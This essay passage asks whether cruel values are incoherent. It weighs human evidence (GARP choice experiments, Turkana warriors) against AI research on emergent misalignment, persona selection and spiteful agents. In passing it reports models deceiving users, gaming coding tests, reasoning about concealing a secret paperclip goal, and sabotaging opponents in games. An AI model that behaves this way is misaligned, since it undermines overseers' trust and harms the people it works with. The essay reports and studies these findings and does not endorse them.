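The persona selection model explains many of these results together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at the AI company Anthropic, describes a language model as something like an author. The model first learns to predict how an enormous amount of text continues. To predict a story about two colleagues competing for a job, for example, it has to represent what each of them wants. It therefore learns to produce many characters, including saints, trolls and murderers. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

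On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably not conscientious, so training on examples of this shifts the model towards characters who would do it, many of whom are malicious in other ways too.

Suppose that a decent Assistant is at first 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and that each piece of insecure code is twice as likely to come from the malicious one. After ten pieces, the odds are

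1,000 : 2¹⁰ = 1,000 : 1,024

or about even. Ten good answers, each twice as likely to come from the decent Assistant, would restore the original odds. If the user asks for insecure code, either character would write it, so the odds never move. This would explain why malice is easy to produce, why it is easy to reverse and why a request for bad code makes it harmless. Marks and colleagues compare the last result to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach him to be a bully.

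Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating. But this account helps explain the finding that models learn broad malice more easily than narrow malice. Human writing contains many characters who are malicious in general and very few who sabotage software but are otherwise kind.

If they are right that a malicious character and a decent one are both available to the model, and that training determines which one it plays, then the ease of retraining a malicious model to be decent is little evidence about whether cruelty is irrational. Similarly, Shakespeare could write Iago without suppressing any pity for Othello, and he could stop whenever he liked.

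Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has no aims of its own and only runs the character, as a computer runs a game. At the other, it has alien goals and uses the character to hide them. If so, studying the Assistant's cruelty may reveal very little about the underlying model's goals.

### Davidad and Alfour on a natural concept of good

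Davidad (the online name of a programme director at ARIA, a British research funding agency) offers a more hopeful interpretation. In *Dialogue*, an exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he says that the best models grasped the "natural abstraction" of good at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would reach independently because it captures something real. Aliens, for example, would presumably have the concept of a circle.

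Davidad once thought that any mind superhuman at everything would be superhuman at morality too. He changed his mind because of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games without learning anything about right and wrong. He still thinks that a mind can have strategic skill without morality. But he now believes that the most efficient way to gain such skill is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by looking for more coherent explanations, and that this leads towards an understanding of good. He takes emergent misalignment as partial support, because a model that can generalise from bad code to bad character can presumably also generalise from a few good deeds to goodness.

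Alfour, whose own projects aim to slow AI development, doubts that anyone has found such a concept, human or machine. He says that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question, and that they regularly try to deceive him. They may understand what people *think* is good without understanding what *is* good. Davidad had suggested comparing morality to calculating integrals. Alfour expects that if the two were alike, we would have standard definitions and classes of solved problems by now. Davidad replies that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

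Davidad explains models' deception by saying that they have grasped goodness but don't reliably act on it, just as a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam. He blames much of the lying on training that rewards models for passing coding tests by any means, and on instructions that treat them as adversaries. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can attribute good behaviour to understanding and bad behaviour to training or instructions.

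Davidad's evidence is also hard for others to check. He thinks existing benchmarks measure goodness poorly, and that people with over 1,000 hours' experience of models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He says that talking to models about a natural concept of good restored his confidence in it. Alfour objects that people who spend that long with any source come to share its associations and tastes, whether or not it is right, so their impressions are poor evidence. Davidad grants that outsiders have reason to be suspicious.

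Alfour seems right about the evidence. But he asks for some things that the case of cruelty doesn't require, such as settling the debate over abortion or finding better voting systems. People who disagree about those questions can agree that it is wrong to burn a boy with an iron just to cause him pain. So a narrower claim, that models which learn human concepts tend to reject cruelty, could survive most of Alfour's objections.

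The argument would fail even if the narrower claim were true. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Davidad tells his interviewer, Vals, that it is crucial that current models absorbed human literature before they began to pursue goals. He thinks that if developers trained a language model from scratch by reward alone, it would be almost impossibly hard to start it in the right direction. His claim is therefore about minds that grow out of human culture, and he accepts that colder minds are possible. One reader of the dialogue also raised the familiar worry that a model might know what good means and not care.

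### What the models learned from us

Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models express distress when users repeatedly request harmful or unethical material. If that is harm aversion, it seems to be the evidence the argument requires, since it would show that a mind with no evolutionary history can be averse to hurting people.

But models also express distress when nobody is in danger. Google's Gemini models have produced anguished text while struggling with difficult programming tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing *Pokémon*. Its play seemed to get worse at those moments, so the change wasn't only in its wording. This is evidence about behaviour and doesn't settle whether the models feel anything. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward such outbursts. They think the most likely explanation is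 that the model predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would express. A developer could also train a model to deny having emotions, and its calm would then be no better evidence of whether it feels anything.

Another of their examples doesn't depend on emotional language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage in which a user tosses a coin. Heads meant that the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails that it would help poison a city's water supply. Although the next words were the user's, not the Assistant's, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many such passages, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before its assistant training, the model usually gave heads and tails about the same probability. So something that works like a reluctance to do harm also affected how the trained model predicted the user's words.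 This seems to have come from the assistant training, since the earlier version was just as familiar with human writing and showed no such preference.

A model can take goals as well as feelings from human writing. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but a machine bent on making them is a standard villain in writing about AI. The model then reasoned quite sensibly about how to keep its secret. Sensible reasoning in one passage is therefore weak evidence of a lasting goal. The same model could write a consistent speech for the militia torturer and, a minute later, an equally consistent one for the boy.

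A malicious model that started writing about guilt and sleepless nights, and then gave up harming people, might be continuing a story like that of Macbeth, who can't sleep after murdering Duncan. Models learn from thousands of such stories, so the change would not clearly show that the model's cruelty had collapsed under its own contradictions, as someone who thinks cruel values are irrational could claim. If Roochnik is right that decent people want villains to break down, their books will have taught models that villains do. A model that stayed cheerfully malicious might also be copying fiction, which has plenty of cheerful villains. A system trained without human writing would have no such stories to copy.

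## What evidence would tell the rival explanations apart?

Language models learn both guilt and cheerful malice from human writing, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether cruelty troubles minds in general. Better evidence would be something we should expect to see if cruelty is incoherent, but not if people find it distressing for some other reason. For example, mammals may have evolved to mind hurting one another, and societies may teach people to mind it.

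According to the incoherence explanation, a cruel value conflicts with something every mind needs in order to reason or act, and distress is how people experience that conflict. A machine with cruel values might feel nothing, but it should show the conflict in other ways, such as circular preferences or a cruel goal that fades as its reasoning improves. More intelligent sadists should be more troubled, because they should be better at noticing the conflict. A cruel mind that reasoned well and stayed cruel would be strong evidence against this explanation.

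On the mammal explanation, distress at cruelty comes from a mechanism that helped animals raise their young and live in groups. We would expect to find it in rats, monkeys and small children who have barely learned any rules, and a cruel mind without it should function perfectly well. It would be strong evidence against this explanation if an AI system trained without human data became reluctant to hurt others as it grew more capable.

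The social explanation is that societies punish cruelty and people learn to punish themselves for it. *Toward a dual process model of moral injury and traumatic illness* takes a similar view of moral injury, which it says involves violating values that are "socially derived and maintained". If this is right, people should feel bad about whatever their neighbours condemn, including harmless things, and should feel little distress about cruelty that their neighbours praise. Distress that persisted despite general praise would count against the explanation. Crockett and colleagues' anonymous shock experiment can't rule it out, because people who have absorbed a rule can feel bad about breaking it even when nobody is watching.

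The explanations can also be combined. Children might be born with a reaction and learn from their society whom to direct it at.

### How far an observation should shift belief

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on the odds between two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, given one) / P(observation, given the other)

All the probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose distress in human perpetrators has a probability of 0.9 under both the incoherence explanation and the mammal explanation. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so observing the distress doesn't change the odds between them. Neither the soldier who still sleeps badly after eleven years nor ten thousand more like him would help us choose between the two explanations.

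Suppose the probability of finding a stable cruel agent of non-human origin is 0.05 if the incoherence explanation is true and 0.6 if the mammal explanation is true. Finding one would then favour the mammal explanation by 12 to 1 (0.6 / 0.05). A person who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 92% confident in the mammal explanation. A person who had thought incoherence ten times as likely should end up with odds of 12 to 10, or about 55% confidence in the mammal explanation.

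The probability is 0.05 rather than 0, even though the incoherence explanation strictly speaking rules such an agent out, because the researchers might be mistaken about what they found. The agent might be callous rather than cruel, or it might become incoherent soon after they stop observing it. Better tests would lower this probability and make the discovery more persuasive.

Failing to find such an agent would be weaker evidence. It would favour incoherence by about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 / 0.4), and only if people had seriously tried to find or build one.

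A stable cruel machine wouldn't help us choose between the mammal and social explanations, since it would have neither mammal ancestors nor a parent who scolded it. To choose between them, we could check whether people feel distress at cruelty even when their society honours it.

| Observation | Incoherence | Mammal | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress in human perpetrators | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
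| A stable cruel agent of non-human origin | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Undiminished distress where society honours cruelty | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Someone who started with equal confidence in all three explanations and then made all three observations would end up at about 6% for incoherence, 73% for the mammal explanation and 21% for the social one. This assumes that exactly one explanation is right and that the observations are independent given that explanation. If we raise the 0.2 to 0.5, the social explanation rises to 40%, while incoherence falls only slightly, to about 5%. The observation in the second row weakens the argument the most.

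### Do sadistic people choose less consistently?

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) used a standard economic test of whether a person's choices are consistent to study whether generosity is rational. They had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger at eight or eleven sets of prices, with a token sometimes worth more to the student and sometimes more to the stranger.

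Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she keeps it or 2 points to a stranger if she passes it on. She keeps 50, so she gets 50 points and the stranger gets 20. Next time, each token is worth 2 points to her or 1 to the stranger. She keeps 10, so she gets 20 points and the stranger gets 50. Each time, she could have produced the other result with 15 tokens left over. Her choices imply that she prefers 50–20 to 20–50 and also 20–50 to 50–20.

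This breaks the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which also forbids reversals that appear only through a chain of choices. People who obey it choose as if they were maximising a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Only 18 of the 176 students broke this rule or a related one, and three had serious violations. The test wasn't especially easy, since about 78% of simulated people choosing at random failed the eight-price version.

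The same test would work if tokens bought the stranger seconds of unpleasant noise instead of money. Researchers could give it to people with high sadism scores and to controls matched for age, intelligence and conscientiousness. Matching for conscientiousness matters because careless people make inconsistent choices about everything. To check for this, both groups should also divide tokens between two snacks.

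But a control who dislikes hurting people would always put every token into money, and so couldn't violate GARP. A fairer test would compare sadistic people buying noise with kind people buying gifts. If the sadists were about as consistent as the givers, it would be hard to argue that cruelty makes people's preferences inconsistent.

This experiment would be cheap, but it would be hard to find enough people who will pay to hurt someone else, because sadism questionnaires mostly identify mild cases. Andreoni and Miller found something close to spite in one session of fewer than 40 students. They gave each student a fixed split of points with a stranger and let her set the value of a point from 0 to 10 cents. If she had 10 points and the stranger had 130, lowering the value from 10 cents to 6 cost her 40 cents and the stranger $5.20. They report that 23% had preferences of this kind. But such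 a student may only dislike being so far behind, and might be just as pleased if the gap narrowed because she received more.

The researchers would also have to analyze choices about each victim separately. *For Love or Reward?*, a study of giving to parents and to strangers, measured how much money a trader could extract from each inconsistent person by exploiting their choices. The amounts were small when choices about parents and strangers were analyzed separately, and much larger when they were combined. The militia torturer, who wants one prisoner to suffer and may not care about the next, would also look inconsistent if the researchers pooled his choices.

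The nearest work on violent people is *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, in which 35 men convicted of serious offences played economic games. It found no link between psychopathy and how the men treated others, but the sample was too small to support firm conclusions, and psychopathy isn't sadism. Researchers might test judgements instead of purchases in people who think their victims deserve to suffer. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applied GARP to people's judgements of what felt morally right across 21 scenarios, in which a person could make up to 152 violations.

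Even a simple animal can pass such a test. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm chooses its food as if it were maximising utility. So a defender who says that cruel preferences are *formally* incoherent is claiming that cruel people fail a test the worm passes.

### Taking the distress away

If researchers could reduce a sadistic person's distress, they could test whether his choices became more consistent. Suppose a man's choices about noise violate GARP six times before he takes a drug that dulls harm aversion and once afterwards. That would suggest that his inconsistency came from the conflict between his wish and his distress, and that the wish alone is nearly consistent. If he still violated GARP six times after taking the drug, while his choices between snacks were consistent throughout, the result would support the incoherence explanation.

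Drugs can already shift harm aversion a little, so researchers would mainly need to add the token choices and a placebo. *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making* provides a precedent for measuring consistency after changing the state of the brain. It reports that people made the fewest GARP violations after a weak current stimulated a region at the side of the brain. It used one-sided statistical tests, which make a positive result easier to get, so someone should repeat the study.

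Habituation is harder to study, since no ethics committee would approve training people to hurt others. Researchers could let volunteers get used to exposing a consenting partner to mild noise, but someone at ease with that may still be horrified by real injury.

### Where raiding brings honour

The Turkana, herders in Kenya, raid their neighbours for cattle and defend their own herds. Raiders may kill people, but in ASU News' *New research indicates effects of PTSD on body vary by culture* (2025), the researchers Matthew Zefferman and Sarah Mathew say the whole community strongly endorses its warriors, who have elevated status. *Little evidence that posttraumatic stress is associated with diurnal hormone dysregulation* reports that nearly all the men in the study community have been in combat. This makes the warriors easier to compare with one another than veterans of different wars.

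According to a summary from Duke University (2021), Turkana warriors have high rates of PTSD symptoms but fewer of the depressive symptoms than American veterans. Among the warriors, symptoms that help a person respond to danger were associated with the amount of combat they had seen, and depressive symptoms with moral violations in combat.

These results fit the social explanation fairly well. Being on edge after an ambush seems not to depend on culture, whereas feeling low seems to depend partly on breaking a rule. But honour didn't eliminate the distress, and the results don't show how much of the remaining distress was about the victims. PsyPost's *American service members are more prone to experiencing depressive PTSD symptoms* (2021) reports that the researchers call their findings preliminary and want studies that follow warriors over time.

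The Turkana also honour raiding, which is a way to get cattle. To fill in the last row of the table, researchers would need to find a society that honours making people suffer for its own sake and ask its members exactly what upset them. Public torture drew appreciative crowds in the past, but researchers can no longer interview those people.

### Agents trained to want another's loss

Building a cruel agent may be easier than finding a society that honours cruelty. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. Spite in this sense is broader than cruelty, since an agent that feels nothing can still have its wants frustrated. According to the same paper, a general desire to do great harm to others is rare in people, but a desire to punish wrongdoers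 is found everywhere.

It also describes how training could produce spite by accident. Suppose developers run five agents together and keep whichever scores highest. An agent that scores 10 can beat a rival on 12 by earning 3 more points or by lowering the rival's score to 8, so the training may reward sabotage as much as skill. Other possible sources are human examples of pointless revenge and the advantage of a reputation for fighting whatever the consequences.

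Some experiments with language models come close to this. In a game in *neuralFOMO* (2025), the model Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first, then gave up four points to lower the score of an opponent that had made an aggressive move. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for exploiting a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma, and it became more selfish in other games. But the second study found selfishness rather than spite, and both models had already learned from human writing.

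A cleaner test, which a student could run on an ordinary computer, would train small agents from scratch in a simulated world with a second agent that gathers food. One group would get a point whenever the gatherer lost food, and the other whenever it gained some. Researchers would then compare how fast the two groups learned, how often their choices broke GARP, and whether their habits lasted when their surroundings changed. They would have to make helping and hurting equally difficult, because destroying food is usually easier than providing it. The gatherer should also be unable to fight back, or the spiteful agents might do badly only because it retaliated.

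A spiteful gatherer-robber would probably be stable. AlphaZero learned chess from scratch by playing against itself, and because one side's win in chess is the other's loss, it was in effect learning to make an opponent lose. Its play stayed coherent. A similar result with the robber would count against the idea that wanting another's loss disrupts planning. It would be weaker evidence about cruelty, because the gatherer doesn't suffer, and the robber has no concept of suffering and is too simple to reconsider its goals. An agent that could reconsider its goals and had learned nothing from people would be a far better test, but nobody knows how to build one.

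### Measuring what a language model prefers

For now, the most capable systems available for such tests are language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 of them pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and made them pick one. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ and some random variation σ²:

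P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the gap between two outcomes' averages into a probability. If x has an average of 2, the other outcome has an average of 1, and each variance is 0.5, the system should pick x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices the researchers left out when fitting it, the more coherent the preferences are.

Larger models had more consistent preferences, and in the largest the chance that three outcomes formed a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) was below 1%. One could test the argument by training a model towards cruelty, adding pairs of outcomes that differ only in whether someone suffers, and checking whether circles became more common.

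Critics doubt that the method measures values. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o similar questions about 11 countries but added a neutral answer, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. Mazeika, in a comment quoted in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, says that the countries come out much closer to equal if models reason before answering. A test for cruelty would need a neutral answer, because a callous model has no reason to prefer either the painful outcome or the painless one. If it has to choose, a quirk of wording may make it look cruel or kind.

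An orderly ranking may also fail to move a model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time. The sadistic students in Buckels's experiment counted letters for the chance to blast a stranger, so a model that ranked suffering highly but wouldn't work to bring it about would be a doubtful example of a cruel agent.

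Averages can also make consistent preferences look circular. Suppose a model plays one of three characters, chosen with equal probability for each question. A kind one would rather free a boy than jail him, and rather jail him than beat him. A stern one prefers jail to a beating and a beating to freedom. The third, who hates prisons, prefers a beating to freedom and freedom to jail. Each character's ranking is consistent, but over many questions the model will choose freedom over jail, jail over a beating, and a beating over freedom, each two thirds of the time.

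Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think this happens in real models. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should kill, it chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred killing the old woman to killing the athlete. Across seven models, several orderings often predicted the choices better than one noisy ordering, though Gemma 4 31B needed only one on three of the four tasks. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, likewise found that no single utility function fits models' estimates of what a person would pay for things.

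These results don't flatly contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who used such varied outcomes that many pairs may have been easy to rank. But they mean that circular choices by a cruel model wouldn't show that its cruelty was incoherent, because the model might be switching between a cruel character and a kind one.

### Where observation runs out

If someone built an agent that wanted suffering for its own sake and whose preferences obeyed the rules of decision theory, that would disprove the claim that cruel values are formally incoherent in any mind. Gibbard's Caligula is already a hypothetical counterexample, but a working agent would also show that such a mind can exist.

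Reflective stability is harder to observe. Researchers could give the agent more facts and more time to think, then check whether it kept its goal, but they could never rule out that further reflection would change it. If the agent did give up cruelty, they would still have to determine whether it had discovered a reason to do so or had malfunctioned.

A defender could also insist that any agent that stays cruel isn't *fully* rational, whatever tests it passes. No observation could refute that, but the defender would then be treating cruelty itself as a sign of irrationality and could no longer offer human distress as evidence.

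A moral realist, who thinks that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, could accept every result described here and still, like Parfit, call the agent's values consistent but mistaken. Someone who denies that there are moral facts would expect the agent to make exactly the same choices, so watching the agent for longer would not favour either view.
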